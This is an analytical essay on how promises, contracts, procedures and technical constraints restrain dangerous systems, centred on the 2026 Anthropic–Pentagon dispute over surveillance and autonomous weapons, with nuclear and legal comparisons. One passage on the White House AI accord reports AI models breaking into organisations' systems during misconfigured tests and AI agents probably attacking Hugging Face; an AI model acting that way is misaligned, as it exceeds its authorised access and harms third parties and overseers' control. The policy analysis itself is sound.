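# Policy assurances and technical constraints in the control of high-stakes systems

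## What separates a promise about how a system will be used from a constraint on it?

People who run dangerous systems (nuclear weapons, passenger aircraft, radiotherapy machines, railways and, more recently, artificial intelligence) have several ways to keep those systems from doing harm. They can announce what they will and will not do, bind themselves by contract, make their staff follow procedures, or have engineers build the machine so that it cannot perform the forbidden act. These measures differ in how hard they are to undo and in whom they restrain. These differences matter most when the person who needs restraining is also authorized to operate the system.

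The US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over this difference in February 2026. The Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", as Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, its "red lines", which were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the armed forces had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He still insisted on all lawful purposes and said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's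 demands* (2026). The Pentagon thus said it did not want to cross the red lines but refused to give up the freedom to do so.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly described the dispute as "less about current intent than about institutional control over constraints" in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026). The two sides also disagreed somewhat on substance. A promise to obey the law covers mass surveillance only if such surveillance is illegal, and Anthropic's chief executive did not accept that premise. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The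 effect of a promise to obey the law also changes when the law changes, or when the lawyers who interpret it do. The Associated Press noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force a year earlier, in the same month that he said he did not want lawyers who act as "roadblocks".

A policy assurance is a statement that someone will or will not use a system in some way, and its author can change it without anyone else's agreement. A contractual constraint is a limit that two parties write into an agreement, which one party can invoke if it learns that the other has breached it. A procedural control is a required human step, such as a checklist or a second person's consent. A technical constraint is a feature of a system or its deployment that blocks an action whatever the user intends, such as the interlock that stops a microwave oven from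 running with its door open.

When the Pentagon itself is at risk, it relies on more than assurances. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted programming that requires suppliers of approved AI services to guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or train public models on it, and to let officials audit their use. As a procedural control, a human must also review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical code.

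### The hierarchy of controls

Occupational safety specialists have long ranked such measures, usually in the five levels of the *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the CDC, the US public-health agency. In a print shop where fumes from solvent-based ink harm workers, the owner can change the process so that it needs no ink (elimination) or switch to plant-based ink (substitution). Failing that, ventilation can remove the fumes before anyone breathes them (an engineering control). Lower down come administrative controls, such as rotating staff so that each spends less time near the press, and last comes personal protective equipment, here a respirator.

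The measures are ordered by how much they depend on people's actions. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A respirator, for example, protects only someone who wears it correctly on every shift. The CDC also says that the best engineering controls are part of the equipment's original design, stop the hazard at its source, need little action from users, do not interfere with the work, and prevent users from modifying them.

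In the CDC's hierarchy of controls, technical constraints correspond to engineering controls, and procedures and internal policies to administrative ones, but the comparison has limits. A print worker does not want to breathe fumes, whereas a person who wants a forbidden result will look for a way around the control, so the main requirement becomes that users cannot modify it. Fumes are also a by-product, but an army buys a weapon for its capacity to kill and cannot eliminate that hazard without giving up the weapon. The hierarchy has no place for contracts, because it assumes one employer with authority over the whole workshop. The CDC also presents the ranking as one of general effectiveness, which leaves room for exceptions.

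### Four questions to ask of any control

A promise differs from a constraint partly in who can remove it. The Department of Homeland Security keeps a list of prohibited uses of AI, but MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must consult colleagues and document the reasons, and cannot waive the law. Still, a prohibition that one official inside the department can lift is weaker than the word suggests.

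Without monitoring, outsiders cannot tell whether a rule about a system's use is being kept. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four of the ten reported that their project's requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that handles education on the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

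A control can fail by allowing an action it should stop or by stopping one it should allow. Parnell's complaint that Anthropic's limits might jeopardise critical operations concerned the second kind of failure. The same worry appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump ordered national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), similarly exclude "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets" from their definition of minimising failure.

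One test is whether a measure binds the authorised user or only outsiders. A lock on an armoury stops a thief but not the armourer. Much of security engineering, including the anti-tamper measures that the Pentagon requires in its autonomous weapons, aims to stop unauthorised parties. Anthropic's red lines applied to the customer. Better passwords could not have enforced them, because the customer held the passwords.

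### One rule in six forms

If a government adopts the rule that no weapon fires without a human decision, it first has to settle what the decision is about. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that even "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. On a loose reading of the rule, switching the weapon on would be decision enough. Directive 3000.09, however, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. This section takes the rule to mean that a person has selected the target or the specific group before the weapon fires.

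| Form of the rule | Who can remove it? | Would anyone notice a breach? | What if it fails or blocks the wrong shot? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The speaker's superiors, at once | Outsiders, after a leak or an accident | The weapon fires; a statement never blocks a shot | Nobody, beyond the cost to reputation |
| Internal directive | The department's leaders or the president | Internal reviewers, if there are enough of them | The weapon fires and discipline may follow; a waiver can free a needed shot | Staff, but not the leaders who can rewrite it |
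| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Courts and committees, if the facts reach them | The weapon fires and prosecution may follow; a mistaken ban lasts until Congress amends it | Officials at every level, leaders included |
| Contract clause | Both parties, or the buyer by changing supplier | The supplier, if it can see the use | The supplier can sue or withdraw, perhaps in mid-operation | The buyer, for that product only |
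| Two-person procedure | The commander who sets it | The second person, on the spot | Two people can err together; one absence can block a needed shot | Each operator alone, but not a superior whom both obey |
| Physical interlock | Anyone able to rewire or redesign the weapon | Inspectors who open it up | It can jam open or shut, and blocks a needed shot as firmly as a forbidden one | Everyone who uses the weapon as built |

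Parnell's sentence is the closest real example of the public statement, but it is narrower than the rule. On a literal reading, he denied only a wish to use AI to *develop* weapons that operate without human involvement. A commander could buy such a weapon ready-made, or buy one that runs on conventional software, without contradicting him.

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's internal policy on autonomous weapons, regulates these weapons without banning them. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" leaves a good deal open. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Some are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that fire at equipment to defend a crewed ship or manned base against a sudden attack.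 The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the directive prohibits no particular weapon system.

The directive is also easy to reopen. In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to warn that a hurried rewrite could remove safeguards requiring that weapons work as expected, stay within a geographic area, allow an operator to terminate an engagement and resist enemy manipulation. He asked six questions and set a two-week deadline. He had to rely on a letter because an internal directive can be adopted or changed without a vote in Congress.

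Unlike an internal policy, a statute has force against the leadership itself. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, stresses that Directive 3000.09 "exists as internal policy rather than statute", and Castro argues that limits grounded in law can become stable expectations. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but committee approval does not make them law. In NSPM-11, Trump forbade the use of AI for unlawful surveillance, but the order ends with the standard provision that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A statute can create such a right if Congress writes one in. But a statute, like the directive, acts after the event and cannot physically prevent a weapon from firing.

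The contract clause depends on bargaining power more than its wording suggests. Rosen recalls that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts within 180 days. Even if neither side can delete a clause on its own, the clause gives little protection if one side can demand a new contract. OpenAI accepted the lawful-use language but reportedly negotiated safeguards alongside it, including cloud-only deployment and cleared engineers inside the Pentagon. These safeguards would at least make a breach easier to notice.

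Of the six forms, only the two-person procedure and the interlock act before the weapon fires. The procedure is aimed at authorised users and, unlike a document, puts a witness beside the operator. It works only as long as the second person is really deciding, because someone who consents to every request within a second complies with the procedure without checking anything.

An interlock is a device that prevents an action until a stated condition is met. On a weapon, it might keep the firing circuit open until an operator presses a switch for the selected target. Fatigue and orders from superiors do not affect it. But it detects only that the switch has closed, not whether the operator considered the target first, so even the strictest form of the rule enforces a stand-in for the human decision. On a remotely operated weapon, the switch also depends on a radio link, so an enemy can prevent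 the weapon from firing by jamming the link.

### Why the boundary is not sharp

An interlock stays in a weapon only while someone in authority wants it there. An official wrote the requirement for it, someone pays for the inspections, and a later official can leave it off the next model. The difference between a policy and a technical constraint is even smaller in software. Before fielding an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, officials must verify that testers have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety requirement, but it also means that a limit written into the weapon's software may be about as easy to change as the rest of the code, at least for people with access to it.

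Anthropic's refusals had the same weakness. Castro notes that the company trains its models to refuse certain high-risk tasks, including help with surveillance. That is a technical constraint, but the Pentagon treated it as a term of business. Amodei wrote that officials threatened to force the company to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government power over private production. NSPM-11 later turned this position into general policy. On its broadest reading, its ban on suppliers who can "prevent use of" a system covers a filter that a company controls and the military cannot switch off. The government may still install an identical filter itself, and remove it.

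Policy can also create technical constraints. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons that break off an engagement or ask the operator for further input if they cannot complete it within the time and area the commander intended. Hegseth's staff could quickly delete this requirement, but weapons already built to meet it would keep behaving this way until someone reprogrammed them.

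## How well have stated policies held when circumstances changed?

Whoever makes a policy assurance can withdraw it alone, so its reliability depends on whether they or their successors still want to keep it when it conflicts with their other goals. Even a sincere promise can fail if an election or boardroom vote brings in leaders who never made it, or if an emergency makes an exception look reasonable. Officials may also keep the words and change their meaning. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, gives two American examples in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. Bush administration lawyers wrote memos reinterpreting the law on torture, and the Obama administration left certain civilians out of its count of drone-strike casualties.

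Promises can fail even when the leaders and the facts stay the same. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The plan that looks best today for some later date may no longer be best when that date arrives. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once people have built houses there, the government's best course is to protect them. People foresee this and build despite the announcement.

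A promise benefits its maker when others believe it, for example by securing loyal staff, customers or a foreign reactor. Once the maker has that benefit, a self-interested maker will keep the promise only if breaking it would lose them at least as much, through damaged reputation or retaliation, as keeping it. The sacrifice needed to keep a promise may be close to zero when it is made and grow later. A company with no dangerous product gives up nothing by pledging to stop work if its product becomes dangerous.

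In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling studied how people can make such promises believable. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim will promise silence, but will have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, or do it in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it. This raises *R* because it gives the kidnapper a way to punish a breach.

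Small yearly risks compound over time. For example, if a policy has an independent 10% chance of reversal each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a 5% yearly risk, the chance is about 60%. These rates are assumed, and real risks are concentrated in certain years. A policy with a 2% risk in each of eight ordinary years and a 30% risk in each of two years when new leaders arrive has about a 42% chance of lasting the decade.

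The odds are worse when a limit depends on several promises. If three suppliers each pledge to refuse the same work, the limit holds only while all three keep their pledges. If each has an independent 10% chance of dropping its pledge each year, the chance that all three last ten years is 4%. If the companies tended to drop their pledges together, the chance would be between 4% and 35%.

### A reactor for peaceful purposes

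In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor and "any products resulting from its use" for peaceful purposes only. Canada could invoke this promise because it was part of an agreement between governments. But India accepted no outside inspection of the reactor, so in practice Canada was relying on India's word.

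On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and so claimed to have kept its promise. The claim had some basis at the time, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes to use nuclear explosions for excavation, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had not signed, had an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. But a nuclear device that can be used for excavation can also be used as a weapon. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, said in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

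Canada had seen the loophole by 1971, when its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi that Canada would reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material in an explosive device. Gandhi declined to interpret the agreements for what she called a hypothetical contingency. Canada suspended cooperation within days of India's 1974 test, but it could not take back the CIRUS reactor or the plutonium, and India ran the reactor until 2010. In the notation above, *R* was real but too small to deter India, and it came only after India had what it wanted.

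The countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines required buyers to explicitly rule out nuclear explosive devices for any purpose and to accept international inspection.

### Three companies' pledges

AI companies' pledges have not lasted as long. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited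 global competition for leadership in AI as one reason for the new principles.

In 2021, OpenAI had a complete ban on military use. Until January 2024, the usage policy its customers accept ruled out "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then deleted the military ban but kept a rule against using its products to develop or use weapons. It said the change allowed work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency.

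This was a reasonable argument, since a ban on all military use also covers defensive software and a military hospital's paperwork. But the narrower rule left more to interpretation. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's openly available models, and a spokesperson said any such use would have to comply with the usage policy. Shoker points out that compliance depends on whether a tool that turns spoken commands into digital ones counts as part of the weapon. She thinks companies keep such policies vague to preserve their leaders' "optionality".

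Anthropic's reversal is the closest parallel to the flood-plain case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would take the lead. But competitors already existed in 2023, when Anthropic had little to lose by making the pledge. By 2026 its models were far more capable, and it might have lost its place in the market by pausing.

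The new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Two days later, Amodei published his refusal to drop the red lines in the company's dealings with the Pentagon. Anthropic gave up one pledge and kept another in the same week, even though the Pentagon was threatening to punish it for the one it kept. The difference may be that refusing the Pentagon risked a contract, whereas pausing would have risked the whole company. Even the red line on weapons is conditional. Shoker notes that Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough, and did not rule out supporting them later. He could therefore change his position without changing his principles if he came to think the models were reliable enough.

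These three cases were chosen only because the pledges failed, so they cannot show how often companies break their pledges. They do show that a company can drop even a specific, well-publicised pledge without asking anyone outside the company.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 has lasted longer than any of these pledges. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, and the January 2023 revision kept its call for "appropriate levels of human judgment". One reason it has lasted may be that it forbids so little. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and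 why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

Shoker argues that Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, was asking only for what American policy already required. But the directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's refusal to support them was stricter than the policy. The Pentagon could reject the company's terms and still fully comply with its own policy.

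The directive's firmest requirements concern engineering and review. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against enemies who take countermeasures. If a weapon changes its behaviour, for example through machine learning, they must test it again. The senior officials must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms.

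The Department of Defense set some limits on the emergency waiver. Any of three under secretaries, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, may ask the Deputy Secretary for one, and it waives the senior review but not the separate chapter on testing. The policy therefore still requires testing for an urgent weapon, but in practice a waiver removes the officials who would have verified the results.

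Outsiders have had little chance to see whether the review works. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon once stated that no weapon had needed the senior review. This meant that either no proposal had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. Later statements were vaguer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

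Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to report waivers. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, each notice must come within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex. These laws let some members of Congress see a reversal but do not prevent one, and a notice may arrive after the Pentagon has used the weapon.

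The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, which passed on 3 September. The order also requires a review every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual review could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but it also gives whoever holds office a regular opportunity to loosen them.

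Meanwhile the Pentagon revised a related doctrine, on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing it. Officials approved the revision in April 2026, and Bloomberg reporters read it. According to their report, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, because the doctrine covers future warfare, while the official described present practice and did not promise that it would continue.

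A Senate committee has proposed making the directive harder to reverse. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review process into law and require that operators be able to intervene, that weapons record how they selected targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, an attempt to open debate in the Senate failed 50 to 46 in July, short of the 60 votes it needed, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and work starts again under the Democratic majorities elected in November.

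### Promises that lasted

The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 23 September 1992. If the yearly risk of reversal had been 10%, the moratorium would have had about a 3% chance of lasting 34 years. Either it was very lucky or the yearly risk was much lower. At a yearly risk of 2%, the chance would have been about 50%.

The U.S. moratorium on nuclear testing began as law. Congress halted testing for nine months, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill in October 1992 although he disliked the restriction. The same law banned tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, presidents have kept the moratorium mainly by choice. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

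Presidents of both parties kept the testing moratorium going because *C* stayed low. The weapons laboratories developed computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and every year their directors report on whether the arsenal is safe and reliable without testing. The United States had also carried out more than a thousand tests, more than any other country, so a general return to testing would have helped its rivals catch up. *R* was high because an international network of seismic and other sensors would probably detect an American explosion, and Russia or China could answer with tests of their own.

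In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The moratorium on explosive tests survived in practice, but partly because officials read the president's words narrowly.

President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 also held, because the United States destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years and converted production sites to other uses. A later president who wanted the weapons would have had to start again. The United States then joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined too, but without inspections it was able to expand its programme in secret, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

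### When a court will rely on an assurance

Judges sometimes have to decide whether a person's safety can depend on a promise. The leading European case is *Othman v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in January 2012. Britain wanted to deport Omar Othman, a cleric better known as Abu Qatada, to Jordan, where courts had convicted him in his absence of terrorist offences. The European Court accepted that torture was common in Jordanian custody. Britain relied on a 2005 memorandum in which Jordan had promised to treat people sent from Britain properly.

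The court held that an assurance is never sufficient in itself, and that judges must ask whether it gives enough protection in practice, in the circumstances of the time. In rare cases, conditions in the receiving country are so bad that no assurance can help. Otherwise the court weighs eleven factors, including how specific the promise is, who gives it, how they have behaved before and whether anyone can check it. The table applies the most relevant factors to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on AI safety that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026.

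| Factor | Jordan's assurance | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge, or the public, read the terms? | Yes | Yes; Trump published the single page |
| Are they specific? | Fairly: they covered prompt access to a judge, independent visits and a fair trial | Partly: four layers of control, but no thresholds or deadlines |
| Can the person who gave it bind those who must carry it out? | Yes; it had approval from the top of the Jordanian state | For now; company leaders can change course, and so can their successors |
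| Is the conduct already illegal? | Yes, though torture continued | In part; hacking is a crime, but the accord creates no legal duty to hold audits |
| Does the author have a good record? | Long and close relations with Britain | Mixed |
| Can outsiders verify compliance? | A local human-rights group would visit, though it had little experience | An outside auditor reports to the company's board |
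| Has a court examined it? | Yes, in Britain | No |

The court accepted Jordan's assurance about how it would treat Othman. It still blocked his deportation, because there was a real risk that Jordan would retry him on evidence obtained by torturing other people, and the memorandum did not address such evidence. Britain then negotiated a treaty with Jordan that did address it. Othman left for Jordan in July 2013, and a Jordanian court acquitted him the following year.

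The accord is weaker on most of these points. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text, each company promises "robust internal controls" over its models, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". Each also promises an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still comply. None of the four layers involves sending the auditor's findings to anyone outside the company.

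The signatories' records also count against them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the accord, and all three have dropped earlier pledges. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The same month OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both incidents happened before the accord, so neither broke it, but both were failures of the kind of control the companies now promise.

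The earlier voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies from 2023 onwards give a rough idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. The average score was just over half the available marks, and most companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they said.

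One strength of the accord is that its promises concern processes, which are easier to check than intentions. Within a year, it should be possible to find out whether each company has appointed an auditor and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and the text allows that lawmakers may later turn the steps into regulation. Trump, however, presented the accord as an alternative to outside enforcement, telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*).

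The two cases also differ in bargaining power. The judges in Strasbourg examined Jordan's promise while Othman was still in Britain, and they could keep him there until the terms improved. The accord's signatories were already training and selling their models when they signed, and nobody could hold the models back until the promises were good enough.

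## What does a contract add to a promise?

A buyer who promises in a contract not to use a product for surveillance can no longer drop that limit without the seller's consent. For this to affect what the buyer does, the contract has to define the limit clearly enough for both sides, and if necessary a judge, to recognise a breach. Someone must have the right to sue or end the agreement, and must find out about the breach. The consequence must also leave the buyer worse off.

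A lease may forbid the tenant to run a workshop in the flat. The landlord can enforce this clause if the neighbours complain about the noise and a court will evict the tenant. The clause achieves little if it forbids only "unreasonable use", if the landlord lives abroad and never hears about the workshop, or if eviction takes two years and the tenant plans to leave in six months.

The buyer's expected loss from a breach is *R* = *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the seller learns of the breach, *q* is the chance that the seller can and will act on it, and *L* is the buyer's loss if the seller does act. For illustration, if *p* is 20%, *q* is 50% and *L* is $50 million, *R* is $5 million. If a rival seller is ready to take over the work and *L* falls to $5 million, *R* falls to $500,000, even though the contract is the same. If the seller never learns of breaches, *R* is zero whatever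 the penalty.

### What the Pentagon's agreements allow

Anthropic's model, Claude, reached the Pentagon in late 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed its own contract with Anthropic. According to The Washington Times (2026), Anthropic included terms barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that both limits came from the company's usage policy. The contract is confidential. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes Anthropic's position slightly differently, saying that the two uses had never been among the use cases in its Pentagon contracts. Leaving a use off the list would be a weaker protection than banning it, because the buyer can argue that a new activity falls under a listed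 use.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has described much wider limits. In March 2026 he said that AI contracts from the Biden years contained dozens of restrictions, and that under one of them commanders could not plan an operation that might lead to explosions, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. He did not name the supplier. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. If he is right, the Pentagon had a better reason to object than the two red lines suggest, but outsiders cannot check his account without the contract text.

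Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to end such limits in an AI strategy memorandum adopted on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract by 8 July. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its makers intended. The memorandum also tells programme managers to buy systems whose components they can swap quickly. This weakens suppliers without changing any contract clause, because a supplier that is easy to replace does little damage by leaving.

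*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger Zvi, reports, partly from private sources, that the Pentagon and Anthropic came close to a new agreement in February. In one disputed clause, which Michael made public, the Pentagon would have promised to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw those two words as a loophole. The Pentagon could decide that an override was inappropriate, for instance because an enemy might exploit it, and the promise would then require nothing. Zvi's sources said that Pentagon officials gave way on most of this wording in the last hours of the talks but insisted on using Claude to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.

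OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts the use of a company's products in government work. Part of the text appears in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Any handling of private information for intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders.

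The weapons clause therefore restricts only what another rule already restricts. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so the clause may apply to very few weapons.

After protests from users and employees, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. "Consistent with applicable laws", the amended contract reads, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. If Zvi's sources are right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI within days much of what it had refused Anthropic. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

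Google followed in April. Reuters, citing a report in The Information that it could not verify, said Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported agreement, the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, and the wording might permit mass surveillance if a human supervises it. Google also reportedly has no veto over lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

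By early May xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar language, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon then announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use", as reported in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Several of the companies said that nobody would use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Unless the contracts contain the same limits, those statements are policy assurances from sellers, who do not control how the Pentagon uses the technology.

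| Agreement | Public wording | If Congress or the Pentagon changes the rules | If officials reinterpret the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | None; reports describe a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | The ban stays until both sides amend it or the contract ends | Little effect, though the sides could dispute what counts as "mass" |
| OpenAI, 27 February 2026 | "All lawful purposes", with limits that cite law and policy | OpenAI says the old rules still apply; most of the wording does not clearly provide for this | The limits move with the new reading |
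| OpenAI, amended 2 March | No intentional "domestic surveillance", including through bought data | The ban probably stays, unless "consistent with applicable laws" makes it depend on them | It depends on whether "surveillance" has its everyday or its legal meaning |
| Google, April 2026, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose"; the system "should not be used for" the two uses without appropriate oversight | The sentence stays, but Google cannot veto a lawful decision | The Pentagon judges what oversight is appropriate |
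| Eight companies, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | On this phrase alone, the limit moves with the law | The limit moves with the new reading |

### Naming a use or citing a law

Suppose one haulage firm's contract forbids drivers to exceed 90 km/h, while a rival's forbids them to exceed the legal limit, which is also 90. If the legislature raises the limit to 110, the rival's drivers may speed up the same day. Lawyers call the rival's clause a dynamic reference because its content changes with the law. A static reference, such as "the legal limit as it stood on 1 January 2026", would have the same effect as naming the speed.

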